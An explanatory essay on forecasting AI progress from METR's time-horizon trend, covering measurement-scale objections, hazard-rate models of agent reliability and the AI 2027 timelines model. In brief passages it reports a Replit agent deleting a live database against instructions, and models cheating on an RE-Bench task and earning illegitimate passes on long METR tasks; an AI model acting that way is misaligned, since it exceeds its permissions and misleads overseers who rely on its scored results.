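A 2025 forum post, *Reactions to METR task length paper are insane*, criticised the trend line for having few points and mixing two kinds of system. Ordinary language models seemed to have stalled at tasks of a few minutes around 2023, the author argued, and the later growth came from reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. If any system that searches for an answer counted, the chess and Go programs of earlier decades would belong on the chart too, and they would flatten the line completely. The author conceded that there were principled reasons to leave them out. A reader replied that ordinary models had not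 stalled, because two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, neither of them a reasoning model, had reached 18 and 28 minutes, compared with 9 for GPT-4o.

The author also pointed out that METR's trend did not lead to AI 2027's dates. Members of the AI 2027 team agreed. They had nearly finished the scenario before METR published, and their forecast allowed for growth faster than METR's long-run trend. Kokotajlo said the METR chart had made him slightly relieved. In 2026 the author added a note to the post: "It looks like I was wrong!"

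### Whether the recent speed is temporary

The best argument so far for expecting a slowdown concerns reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. This works well when a computer can check the answer, and Newsroom America credits it with the recent gains in coding and mathematics.

Suppose a company uses 1% of its training compute for reinforcement learning. It can increase that amount a hundredfold while only doubling its total training compute. Another tenfold increase would multiply that doubled total by more than five. After the hundredfold increase, reinforcement learning can grow only about as fast as the company's whole computing budget, which is about threefold a year on Aschenbrenner's figures. If the fast doublings since 2024 came from that hundredfold increase, growth should fall back towards the older pace once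 companies have completed it. People who made this argument early in 2026 expected the slowdown that year or the next.

Evidence on where progress sped up supports the first half of the argument. In *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, the research group Epoch AI found an acceleration on three measures weighted heavily toward programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check automatically. It found none on WeirdML V2, a machine-learning benchmark on which models work without external tools. Companies have not focused on that setting in reinforcement learning. Epoch AI cautions that it had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, too little to detect a change reliably.

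The link between spending and progress looks looser in 2025. Before that year, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had thought that a large expansion of reinforcement learning might bring 8-hour horizons by the summer. Companies did expand it, but GPT-5 arrived in August with a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) estimated doubling times of 135 days for 2025 so far, 185 for 2024 and about 210 historically. Growth was perhaps 50% faster than before, without any very large jump. If a big increase in spending produces only a moderate speed-up, then ending that increase might cause only a moderate slowdown.

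The predicted slowdown had not appeared by November 2026. If growth had returned to the old pace at the start of the year, horizons would have been near 20 hours, about half of what Faisal reported. Progress at Anthropic even seems to have sped up. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR estimates that the company's progress has about doubled in speed. According to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary on the assessment, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026; RSI stands for recursive self-improvement), the comparison is with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, and the interval runs from 1.3 to 3 times. That baseline was already the period of fast growth that the reinforcement-learning argument was meant to explain.

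This evidence has weaknesses. Mowshowitz grants that a reader who looked only at Anthropic's public models could see a one-time jump at Claude Mythos rather than a lasting acceleration. The case for lasting acceleration depends on unreleased models, and METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR also attributes most of the acceleration to AI's help with research, the subject of "Adding the speed-up from AI that helps to build AI". That help could make up for a shrinking contribution from reinforcement learning. If so, the original argument was right that this contribution would shrink but wrong about how that would affect the pace of progress.

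A slowdown in 2027 remains possible and would push back the forecast date. If horizons double every 3.6 months until the end of 2027 and every seven months afterwards, they reach 2,000 hours in early 2029, about 27 months after November 2026. That is seven months later than with no slowdown, and a year earlier than if the slowdown had begun in November 2026.

### Equal steps on the chart and equal steps in ability

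All of this treats the horizon as a sensible scale for progress. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI capability, including the horizon, is the kind of scale that people's claims require. Temperature in degrees Celsius is an interval scale, because going from 10 to 20 degrees is the same increase as going from 20 to 30. Exam marks mostly give only an order. If one pupil gets six out of ten and another gets four, the first is probably better at maths, but it would be absurd to say 50% better. Lewis thinks that AI benchmarks are like exams in this respect, and that "AI is improving exponentially" is absurd in the same way.

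His main evidence comes from METR's own data. A linear chart of the percentage of tasks each model solved looks almost the same as METR's logarithmic chart of horizons, with a straight line up to about 2024 and a steeper one after it. Each additional 6 percentage points corresponds to roughly one doubling of the horizon, so steady growth in the percentage appears as exponential growth in the horizon.

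Lewis suggests that hours grow exponentially while scores grow steadily because the time a person needs for a task seems to rise exponentially as the task gets harder for them. An adult who knows the multiplication tables answers in a second what a young child must work out, but the same adult might need weeks with a textbook for a question that a doctoral student in mathematics could answer quickly. Lewis cites research on human response times that fits this pattern, and METR's finding that its own engineers were about ten times faster than outside contractors on tasks from METR's code. A "two-hour task" therefore takes two hours only for a certain kind of person. If this explanation is right, the exponential comes from how long people take, and the models' ability might be rising in a straight line.

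Taking hours literally as units of ability also has strange consequences. By Lewis's figures, Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes and Opus 4.6 one of 719. The increase of 426 minutes is larger than Opus 4.5's entire horizon, so a minor version update would count as a greater advance than the entire previous history of AI. Lewis admits that this example may be unfair, because Opus 4.6 was above the trend and its interval is very wide, but the step from Opus 4.1 to 4.5 gives the same result with better data. Measured in doublings, the step from 4.5 to 4.6 is only 1.3. That sounds far more reasonable, but it still means choosing a scale because its answer sounds better.

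### Whether the 2024 acceleration came from the tasks

Lewis also doubts that progress really sped up in 2024. METR's set combines very short software tasks with a collection of longer ones, and he finds that the line steepens near a score of 25%, about where models finish the short tasks and move on to the long ones. The long tasks may separate models more sharply. For example, if an improved model completes each small step of a job 95% of the time instead of 90%, its success rate rises by 5 percentage points on a one-step task, but by 25 points, from 35% to 60%, on a ten-step task where every step must go right.

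The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that combines many benchmarks, also shows an acceleration in 2024, and people often cite it as independent confirmation. Lewis points out that many new benchmarks of mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning appeared around then. In the fitted index, benchmarks from 2024 onwards separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as older ones. Both measures could therefore have the same fault, because their tests began to suit reasoning models just as those models arrived. He calls the evidence far from conclusive, since the newer benchmarks might simply be sharper tests that the index has handled correctly. WeirdML shows no acceleration, which fits Lewis's explanation, because it is a single benchmark that separates models less sharply, but fits the reinforcement-learning explanation equally well.

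The two explanations lead to different forecasts. If a burst of spending caused the faster growth, growth should slow again. If growth only looks faster because long tasks separate models more sharply, the faster pace should continue as long as METR uses such tasks. In that case, the doubling time from 2023 or later is the right one to extend, even though AI progress itself didn't change in 2024. The fast pace has lasted through 2026, which fits Lewis's account, or a real and lasting acceleration, somewhat better than a one-off burst.

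### Fitting difficulty instead of assuming it

Nguyen and Fithian approached the problem of unequal steps statistically. They used item-response theory, a set of methods from educational testing that estimates the ability of each test-taker and the difficulty of each question together. They replaced METR's straight-line link between difficulty and the logarithm of human time with

log-odds of success = α − β f(log₂ t)

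where α is the model's ability, t is the human time for the task, β is a slope that all models share, and f is a spline, a flexible curve whose shape comes from the data. They required only that f never fall as tasks get longer. This is how they found the nearly flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes.

A flexible curve can always fit old data better, so they tested it on tasks they had not used to fit it. They divided METR's 79 task families into five groups, fitted the curve on four and predicted the results on the fifth, repeating this for each group. Their method scored better on all twelve measures of prediction quality they used. For the strongest models the old and new curves nearly coincide, so the flat stretch hardly affects the trend's recent slope.

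Their work also clarifies what a step on METR's chart means. Because the models share one slope, a given gain in ability multiplies the odds of success by the same factor on every task. With the slope worked out earlier for GPT-5, a model with twice the horizon has about 1.8 times the odds of success on any given task. These abilities closely match METR's chart (an R² of 0.996, where 1 would be perfect), so progress has been regular even in a unit that has nothing to do with hours. Lewis would answer that this unit measures success on test questions, which may not be the same as skill at software engineering, and the statistics are consistent with his objection.

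### Which predictions survive

Forecasts of dates depend least on the choice of scale. If someone relabels the vertical axis in any way that keeps the models in order, the trend line bends with the points and still crosses the relabelled 2,000-hour mark in the same month. The forecaster needs a scale on which growth has been regular, even if it doesn't measure "true" capability, and separate evidence that the mark corresponds to something important in the world. Rankings also stay the same, so it is safe to say that one model is better than another when the gap is clearly larger than the error.

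Claims about the size or speed of improvement are harder to defend. Whether the latest model was the biggest leap so far can depend on whether the leap is measured in minutes or in doublings. The finding that Anthropic's progress has doubled in speed faces the same objection, because it assumes that a point near the top of a capability index represents as much progress as a point lower down. Lewis advises asking narrower questions, each measured in its own units, such as the number of security incidents when the worry is cyberattacks. He considers economic indicators the least bad summary of AI as a whole.

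Even a forecast of a date assumes that the regularity continues where nobody has measured it. Another flat stretch like the one from 2 to 30 minutes, which spans 3.9 doublings, would bring the date forward. If tasks between 40 and 600 hours were all about equally hard for AI, an agent that could do the 40-hour tasks could soon do the 600-hour ones, and a forecast of 20 months to reach a working year would be up to 14 months too long. A steep stretch would delay the date.

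## Setting the threshold: how long a task, and how reliably

A forecaster has to choose a task length and a success rate before reading a date off the trend line. At a 50% success rate, the line reaches tasks that take a person a working year somewhere between 2028 and 2030. But the trend doesn't show that a superhuman coder needs to handle tasks of that length, or that succeeding half the time would be good enough.

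Engineers may spend years on one codebase, but most of their work comes in smaller pieces. If a company can divide a project into tasks of a few days and fit the results together, agents with a horizon of a few weeks might do nearly all of it. But much of an engineer's skill lies in dividing the project well and in noticing, months later, that an early decision was a mistake, and short tasks test neither skill. Requiring a long horizon can also roughly correct for METR's tasks being tidier than real work, although a forecaster who adjusts for that separately, as the AI 2027 team did, would count the same gap twice.

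The success rates that matter most to employers are the hardest to measure. METR can estimate the horizon best at a 50% success rate, but few employers would accept work that is wrong half the time. Most forecasters have settled on 80%, which is still far below what people expect of software that runs unattended.

### What forecasters have required

The AI 2027 scenario required an 80% horizon of years for a superhuman coder, and the team's later forecasts for the Automated Coder began with a similar requirement. Kokotajlo's median requirement was an 80% horizon of three years until April 2026, when he lowered it to one year. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) attributes the change to how impressive Claude Opus 4.6 was.

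Cutting the requirement to a third removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months at the four-month doubling time Kokotajlo was then using. His median date for the Automated Coder moved much further, from late 2029 to mid-2028, mainly because he had also shortened the doubling time from five and a half months to four.

Opus 4.6 had an 80% horizon of only about 70 minutes, which is 10.7 doublings short of a 2,000-hour working year. At a steady four months per doubling, agents would reach a one-year horizon in September 2029, more than a year after Kokotajlo's median. So even with the lower requirement, his forecast required doubling times to shorten. The new figure was also a judgement about one model's usefulness, since nobody has yet seen how well an agent with a one-year horizon would replace a company's engineers.

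### A constant chance of failure

Anyone who wants a success rate other than 50% or 80% needs a rule for converting between them. Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, took one from survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies how long patients live and machines run. Its central quantity is the hazard rate: the chance of failing in the next moment, given survival until now. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent's hazard rate is constant for each minute that a person would need for the task. The chance of success is then

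P = 2^(−t/h)

where t is the human time for the task and h is the agent's 50% horizon. This is the formula for radioactive decay, with the horizon as the half-life.

The formula would hold if a long task were a series of steps that all had to go right and agents rarely recovered from mistakes. Under those conditions, doubling a task's length squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work would have a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's, so being able to do one day's work doesn't mean it can do two days' work as reliably.

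Solving for t gives the horizon at any success rate p as h × log₂(1/p). The 80% horizon is 0.32h, the 90% horizon is 0.15h and the 99% horizon is 0.0145h. Each "nine" of reliability, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, divides the horizon by about ten. Ord calculated that if horizons double every seven months, the 80% horizon would reach any given length about one year after the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon about four years after it. If they double every four months, those delays shrink to about six months and two years.

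GPT-5 has a 50% horizon of 137 minutes. Ord's formula gives it a 99% horizon of 2 minutes, while METR's logistic curve gives 29 seconds. On that curve, 99% success means odds of 99 to one, and ln 99 divided by GPT-5's slope of 0.565 is 8.13, so the 99% point is 8.13 halvings below 137 minutes. METR has measured neither figure, and both come from extending a curve that its data support mainly in the middle.

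Ord found that his formula fitted the agents of early 2025 about as well as METR's curve did, with one adjustable number instead of two, but it did not fit people. METR's human participants succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. With a constant hazard, they would have had a 0.4% chance of success on 12-hour tasks, but they succeeded more than 20% of the time. Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting their own mistakes, but noted that combining results from strong and weak participants could produce the same pattern.

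### Tests on newer agents

Hamilton (2026) tested the idea with a more flexible curve, the Weibull:

P = 2^(−(t/h)^κ)

If κ is 1, this is Ord's formula. If κ is below 1, the hazard falls as the task goes on, so an agent that has survived the early stages becomes less likely to fail. Hamilton estimated κ to be below 1 for every model, mostly between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best ones, and about 0.37 for people. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord accepted that his constant-hazard hypothesis was probably wrong.

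The published horizons of later models point the same way. A constant hazard makes the 50% horizon 3.1 times as long as the 80% horizon. These figures come from METR's data file as of October 2026, which Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reproduces:

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 hours | 49 minutes | 6.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.9 hours | 66 minutes | 5.4 |
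| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 hours | 70 minutes | 10.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.4 hours | 90 minutes | 4.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.7 hours | 54 minutes | 6.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early) | 17.4 hours | 3.1 hours | 5.6 |

Every ratio is well above 3.1, partly because of how METR fits its curve. The logistic formula predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, but agents occasionally fail them, which flattens the whole curve. When METR counted every task under 15 minutes as passed by Opus 4.6, the model's 50% horizon fell to 9 hours and its 80% horizon nearly doubled, reducing the ratio from ten to about four. METR also found that giving all models the same slope predicted results on unseen tasks better than fitting a slope to each, so the differences between the ratios in the table may be mostly noise.

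Such data can also suggest a falling hazard when the agent's hazard is constant on every task. Suppose that its half-life is one hour on half of the tasks and eight hours on the others. It would succeed at 55% of two-hour tasks. A single constant hazard would then imply 9% success on eight-hour tasks, but the agent would succeed at 25%, nearly all of them the easier kind. It appears to become more reliable as a task goes on because the tasks it has not yet failed are mostly the easier ones. Ord raised this possibility in a footnote in 2025.

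Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that the two explanations cannot be told apart from a curve like METR's when it is as flat as the curves for most recent models. Repeated runs of the same task are more informative, because differences between tasks make those runs agree with one another. Zhao reanalysed METR's repeated runs and found no evidence that hazards fall within a task. The hazard seemed to rise for several of the strongest models, but in the newer data this result disappeared when Zhao kept only the tasks on which METR had timed people.

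Even this analysis assumes that the first hour of an eight-hour task is as hard as a one-hour task. Zhao tested the assumption with two openly available models on a long chain of simple steps, each of which a program could check. With one of the models, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, raising the requested length from 48 steps to 96 lowered the success rate on the first 48 steps by about 31 percentage points. Roughly half of the drop came from longer lists in the prompt. The task was artificial, so the size of the effect may not carry over to software work. METR's scores could not reveal such an effect, however, because they record only whether the finished task passed. Evaluators could look for it by recording whether each run is still on course at a few fixed checkpoints.

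### Why a few hundred tasks cannot settle it

The three curves for GPT-5 differ most in the range an employer would most want to know about. The Weibull column uses a κ of 0.6, which is Ord's summary of Hamilton's estimates.

| Success rate | Constant hazard | METR's logistic curve | Weibull |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 137 minutes | 137 minutes | 137 minutes |
| 80% | 44 minutes | 25 minutes | 21 minutes |
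| 90% | 21 minutes | 9 minutes | 6 minutes |
| 99% | 2 minutes | 29 seconds | 7 seconds |

These curves imply failure rates of about 1%, 3% and 5% on two-minute tasks. Fifty such tasks would produce, on average, 0.5, 1.5 or just under 3 failures, and chance could easily hide differences that small. Running the same fifty tasks again adds little because an agent tends to repeat its result, so evaluators need several hundred different tasks of about that length. METR's whole TH1.1 set has 228 tasks of all lengths. Hamilton estimated that telling the curves apart where failure rates are near 0.01% would take 10,000 to 20,000 tasks. At that level, a few tasks with faulty scoring or ambiguous instructions would cause more failures than the agent's own errors.

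Short tasks may also be a poor guide to reliability on long ones, because an agent's slips on two-minute questions may have different causes from its failures in the middle of a long project. Nguyen and Fithian's flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes also suggests that no simple formula holds in that range. Hamilton found that the Weibull and logistic curves fitted METR's data about equally well, but according to Ord, the Weibull gives a 99% horizon only a twentieth as long as the logistic does when both are fitted to the same data. Ord called 99% horizons "deeply uncertain", and that uncertainty carries over to any forecast that depends on one.

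### Whether 80% is enough for unsupervised work

Many sceptics think that horizons measured at 50% or 80% success set too low a standard, because real work strings tasks together. An agent that gets each task right 80% of the time completes a chain of twenty without error about 1% of the time. At 95% per task, it still does so only 36% of the time. Safety engineers work to far stricter standards, such as the American aviation regulator's target of at most one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. Agents have also made serious mistakes in practice. For example, an assistant from the software company Replit deleted a live database after being told not to. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) adds that, at 80% success, the horizons OpenAI and Google report for their own research work are far shorter than the benchmark trend implies. "Checking benchmark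 results against real work" examines this comparison.

Requiring higher reliability delays the forecast date but does not necessarily remove it. In its original paper, METR found doubling times of 212 days at 50% reliability and 213 days at 80%. The two horizons have also grown at similar rates in newer models, by a factor of 3.6 at 50% and 3.8 at 80% from Claude Opus 4.5 to Mythos Preview. METR expects the same trend at higher success rates. If so, moving the requirement from 80% to 99% adds a fixed number of doublings: 4.5 with a constant hazard, 5.7 with GPT-5's logistic curve and 7.5 with the Weibull. At four months per doubling, the delay would be 18 to 30 months. That is three to five times the effect of Kokotajlo's cut in the required task length from three years to one, although forecasters have argued much more about task length.

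An Automated Coder may not need 99% reliability, though. Human engineers make mistakes constantly, and companies cope by testing code, reviewing it and undoing bad changes. The reliability required depends on how often errors get past these safeguards and how much damage they then do.

An agent that succeeds only half the time can still be useful if its work is quick to check. Suppose an employee checks each result and redoes the task when the agent has failed. If checking takes a tenth as long as doing the task, an agent with a 50% success rate reduces the employee's work by 40%, and one with an 80% success rate reduces it by 70%. If checking takes half as long as the task, the first agent saves no time. Quick checking helps to explain how coding assistants became popular while still unreliable. A company can't rely on employees' checks to reach the Automated Coder, where no human engineers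 remain to do them, so programs or other AI systems have to catch the errors.

### When retries help

If a program can check whether a result is correct, an agent that fails can try again. But retries don't help with tasks the agent always fails, and GPT-5 always failed about a third of the tasks that take a person around two hours.

The check also has to catch wrong results. The following table is based on GPT-5's record on those two-hour tasks, with a third always solved, a third never solved and the rest solved half the time. It assumes that the agent keeps trying until a result passes the check, and that the check never rejects correct work.

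| Check | Attempts | Correct result accepted | Wrong result accepted | Nothing accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 1 | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| Perfect | Up to 10 | 67% | 0% | 33% |
| Misses 10% of errors | 1 | 50% | 5% | 45% |
| Misses 10% of errors | Up to 10 | 64% | 25% | 12% |
| None | 1 | 50% | 50% | 0% |

If the check is perfect, retries can only help, and the company knows which tasks still need attention. If the check misses one error in ten, ten attempts raise the share of correct results from 50% to 64%, but the share of accepted work that is wrong also rises, from 9% to 28%, because each further attempt at a task the agent cannot do is another chance for a wrong answer to pass the check.

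Assuming that checks miss one error in ten may not be pessimistic. According to Metavert, METR reported in May 2026 that on tasks longer than eight hours, at least 16% of the runs scored as successes were found on review to be illegitimate. METR had carefully written the programs that scored these runs, for tasks chosen because a program could score them.

Retries work better on small pieces than on whole projects. In the earlier chain of twenty steps at 95% each, suppose a reliable check follows every step and the agent gets one fresh attempt after a failure. If the second attempt is independent of the first, each step succeeds 99.75% of the time and the whole chain 95% of the time, up from 36%. Zhao's experiment gives this some support. When one of the models restarted halfway through the chain from a value known to be correct, its error rate on the second half fell back to about the level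 of a short task. Software suits this approach because engineers can test many components separately. The approach is much less useful for deciding what to build or which experiment to run, because nobody can verify the halfway point.

### Consistency measured apart from accuracy

An agent that succeeds 80% of the time is much easier to use if it always fails on the same fifth of tasks, because its users can learn to do those tasks themselves. METR's data give some reason to hope that failures are consistent in this way. Zhao cites an analysis by Merlet Echavarría of the task length at which four runs in a row all succeed half the time. That length is about 2.3 or 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary 50% horizon. If runs were independent, it would be nearly eight times shorter, assuming a curve with GPT-5's slope.

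Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton University (2026) reached a gloomier conclusion with other tests. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* examined 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, and 26 from τ-bench, which simulates customer service. Each agent attempted every task five times. It also faced five rewordings of the instructions, deliberate faults in its tools and changes in the format of its data, and had to state how confident it was in each result.

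Over those two years accuracy rose substantially, but the overall reliability score improved only slightly, with moderate gains on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA. Agents that could solve a task often did not solve it on every attempt. Most handled broken tools well, but many had trouble when someone rephrased the request. Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones, and sometimes less.

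The study's consistency score makes the lack of progress look somewhat worse than it is. For each task the score is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. An agent scores 1 if it always fails or always succeeds, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. A model that goes from never solving a hard task to solving it in half of its runs has improved, but its consistency score on that task falls from 1 to 0. Flat consistency is therefore partly what one would expect as agents take on harder problems. The score must also rise eventually if accuracy approaches 100%. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that their measures involve subjective choices and that two benchmarks cover only a narrow part of what agents do.

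Rabanser and colleagues found that recent models estimate their average success rate much better than older ones did. On GAIA, however, recent models are no better at telling which of their answers are wrong, and some of the newest are worse at it. If an agent can't flag its own failures, people or other programs have to check all of its work instead of only the flagged parts. Rabanser and colleagues therefore argue that the required reliability should depend on how an agent is used. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time and fails unpredictably may be a good assistant but an unacceptable replacement for a human assistant.

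### Whether any horizon is enough

By August 2026, the AI Futures Project had become unsure which time horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) lists this among the "huge weaknesses" of the project's method. For example, an agent might complete self-contained tasks of any length but still be unable to work out what a vague request means or judge whether a finished system is any good. Its horizon on METR's tasks would then grow without limit, but the company would still need its engineers.

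The group responded by adding two other ways to set the level, one based on company revenue and the other on how much AI speeds up programmers (covered in "Adding the speed-up from AI that helps to build AI"). All three methods gave similar dates. Lifland and colleagues found this somewhat encouraging, although the same three people had chosen the settings for each method.

A forecaster who still works from horizons can at least use a range of requirements instead of a single figure. If the required task length ranges from one working month to ten working years, the forecast date varies by about 28 months, assuming a fixed success rate and a doubling every four months. Uncertainty about whether the job needs 80% or 99% reliability adds another 18 to 30 months.

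## Running the AI 2027 timelines model and finding its faults

A forecaster who is unsure about the doubling time, the threshold and several other inputs can draw each one at random from a plausible range, calculate the resulting date, and repeat this thousands of times. The results form a probability distribution over dates. Lifland and Jurkovic did this for *AI 2027* in April 2025. Their model is a useful example because they published the code and a critic checked it closely.

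The model forecasts when the leading AI company will have a superhuman coder, and its definition of one is more detailed than the story's. The company must be able to run thirty times as many agents as it has research engineers, using 5% of its computing power. Each agent must finish coding tasks thirty times faster than the company's best engineer. Lifland and Jurkovic estimated the date in two ways. One extends METR's trend in time horizons, and the other starts from a benchmark of AI research tasks and adds time for the parts of the job that the benchmark leaves out.

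### Extending the time horizon

The time-horizon method has seven main inputs. The table gives each forecaster's median, with an 80% range in brackets.

| Input | Lifland | Jurkovic |
|---|---|---|
| 80% horizon at the start | 15 minutes | 15 minutes |
| First doubling time | 4.5 months (2.5–9) | 4.5 months (2.5–9) |
| Horizon required | 10 years (1 month–1,200 years) | 1.5 months (16 hours–2 years) |
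| Chance of exponential / superexponential / subexponential growth | 45% / 45% / 10% | 50% / 40% / 10% |
| Extra time to become fast and cheap enough | 4 months (0.5–30) | 4 months (0.5–30) |
| Lead of internal models over public ones | 1.2 months (0.25–6) | 1.2 months (0.25–6) |
| Speed-up of algorithmic progress from a superhuman coder | 8.5 times (2.5–40) | 5.5 times (2–20) |

Task lengths are in working time, so ten years means 20,000 hours. The starting horizon is Claude 3.7 Sonnet's. The doubling time is a compromise between METR's figures of 7 months for 2019 to 2025 and 3.5 months from 2024, and 2.5 months on another coding benchmark, SWE-bench Verified. The extra four months are needed because an agent with the required horizon only has to match human speed and cost, but a superhuman coder must be far faster. The last step subtracts the time by which internal AI models are ahead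 of public ones, since METR's figures came from public models.

In superexponential runs each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, and in subexponential runs 10% more.

### Why the superexponential curve reaches infinity

Let D be the time the first doubling takes, and d the fraction by which each later doubling is shorter than the last. The doublings take D, D(1 − d), D(1 − d)² and so on. This is a geometric series, and the first n doublings take a total of

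T = (D/d) × (1 − (1 − d)ⁿ)

As n grows, (1 − d)ⁿ shrinks towards zero, so the total approaches D/d and never exceeds it. Infinitely many doublings therefore fit into a finite time, and the horizon becomes infinite at D/d. For example, with D = 4 months and d = 0.1, starting from 15 minutes:

| Doublings | Horizon reached | Exponential | Superexponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8 hours | 20 months | 16 months |
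| 11 | 3 working months | 44 months | 27 months |
| 20 | 131 working years | 80 months | 35 months |
| 50 | 140 billion working years | 200 months | 39.8 months |
| Infinitely many | Infinite | Never | 40 months |

The two curves are only four months apart after five doublings, but the superexponential one rises from a time horizon of three working months to infinity in its last 13 months.

The April model used d = 0.1 in every superexponential run. With its median D of 4.5 months, the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, around the start of 2029. The time needed to reach a given horizon depends heavily on d. Reaching Lifland's required horizon takes 16.3 doublings, which is 73 months at a constant pace, 51 if d is 0.05, 37 if it is 0.1 and 28 if it is 0.15.

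### From months of progress to a date

These are months of progress at the 2024 pace, and the model assumes that AI will quicken that pace before the superhuman coder arrives. It applies AI's help only to algorithmic progress, which it counts as half of the total. If x is the share of the required progress already made, then with Lifland's medians the published code multiplied the speed of algorithmic progress by

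m = 1.1 × (8.5/1.1)^x

and took the overall pace as the average of m and 1. Progress starts about 5% faster than in 2024 and ends nearly five times as fast. Over the whole period, this cuts the waiting time almost in half.

A single run with every input at its median, starting in April 2025, gives these results:

| | Lifland | Jurkovic |
|---|---|---|
| Doublings needed | 16.3 | 9.9 |
| Progress needed, exponential | 77 months | 49 months |
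| Progress needed, superexponential | 41 months | 33 months |
| Date, exponential | July 2028 | July 2027 |
| Date, superexponential | December 2026 | October 2026 |

The full simulation draws most inputs from lognormal distributions, in which a value is as likely to be at least double the median as at most half of it. It also picks a curve shape for each run. Lifland's median from the simulation was August 2027, between the two dates in the table, as expected from a mixture of the two curves.

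Lifland's required horizon is more than eighty times as long as Jurkovic's. Their forecasts differ by a year on the exponential curve, but by only about two months on the superexponential curve. The second gap is small partly because Lifland also expected a larger speed-up from AI, and partly because the later doublings take so little time that the required horizon hardly matters.

### Adding up the gaps between a benchmark and the job

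The other method, "benchmarks and gaps", starts with RE-Bench, METR's set of seven research-engineering tasks, such as making machine-learning code run faster. Lifland and Jurkovic left out two tasks because models could succeed at one by luck and cheated on the other. They defined saturation as an average score of 1.5, roughly what they thought the best human could reach with eight hours per task. The best model had scored about 0.6.

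The forecasters fitted an S-shaped curve to past record scores, assuming a ceiling of about 2.0, and the curve reached 1.5 during 2026. Each then chose a range for the saturation date. Jurkovic's 80% range ran from August 2025 to November 2026, while Lifland's extended to January 2031.

An agent that saturates RE-Bench still can't do an engineer's job, so the forecasters listed what it would lack and estimated how many months of progress, at the 2024 pace, each gap would take to close:

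| What the agent must still learn to handle | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month-long tasks with clear instructions and tests | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Codebases of more than 500,000 lines | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Vague goals, with no tests supplied | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several projects that interact | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| The company's own specialised projects | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| The required speed and number of copies | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
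| Anything overlooked | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |

The model computes the first gap from time horizons, much as in the other method. The other gaps are judgements with varying amounts of data behind them. For the gap in feedback, Jurkovic looked at METR's tasks, where agents' results on the messier ones lagged 7 to 15 months behind those on tidy ones. The FutureSearch forecasters were more worried because agents on RE-Bench had checked their score 25 to 37 times an hour, compared with about three times for human experts. An agent that relies so heavily on a scoring program may do badly without one. Lifland multiplied three rough ranges together with the help of OpenAI's o3-mini and got 0.8 to 45 months.

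The simulation samples the gaps as correlated quantities, so a run with one large gap tends to have other large gaps. It then applies the speed-up from AI. It also slows progress in the late 2020s, on the assumption that companies cannot keep increasing their spending and research staff at the same rate without a superhuman coder.

A reviewer objected in *Comments on AI 2027* that this way of forecasting has a poor history, because people tend to discover new gaps after AI has crossed the ones they listed. A reply to the comment said that, with earlier benchmarks, it had usually been clearer that solving them would leave AI far from superhuman coding. The objection still seems strong to me. The model allows for unlisted gaps in the last row of the table, where the estimates run from 3 to almost 15 months, but there is no obvious way to measure gaps that nobody has thought of.

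### The dates by forecaster

These are the medians and 80% ranges that the forecasters published in April 2025:

| Forecast | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time-horizon method | 2027 (2025–2039) | 2027 (2025–2033) | None |
| Benchmarks and gaps | 2028 (2025–after 2050) | 2027 (2025–2044) | 2032 (2026–after 2050) |
| All things considered | 2030 (2026–after 2050) | 2028 (2026–2040) | 2033 (2027–after 2050) |

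The last row gives each forecaster's own judgement after allowing for factors outside the models, such as geopolitics and the economy. Each judgement was later than the forecaster's model output. FutureSearch's forecasters endorsed the benchmarks-and-gaps method in *Superhuman coding in AI 2027* but cautioned that working within a framework makes it hard to consider every factor. They used the same structure with different inputs and got a median four or five years later than Lifland's and Jurkovic's, so the method did not by itself imply an early date.

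### Whether the curve has any support

The most detailed criticism was *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, published in June 2025 by titotal, a pseudonymous computational physicist. Its strongest objection was to the superexponential curve, which had 40–45% of the probability although the write-up contained little argument for it.

One of its arguments was that companies now released models sooner after training them, so growth was more superexponential than it looked. But if companies had held earlier models longer before release, the actual gaps between models were longer than the chart suggested, and growth was slower. Lifland and Jurkovic withdrew the argument. They had also cited the faster doublings since 2024, which titotal considered weak evidence because a temporary burst or a new, faster exponential would look the same. Lifland and Jurkovic agreed.

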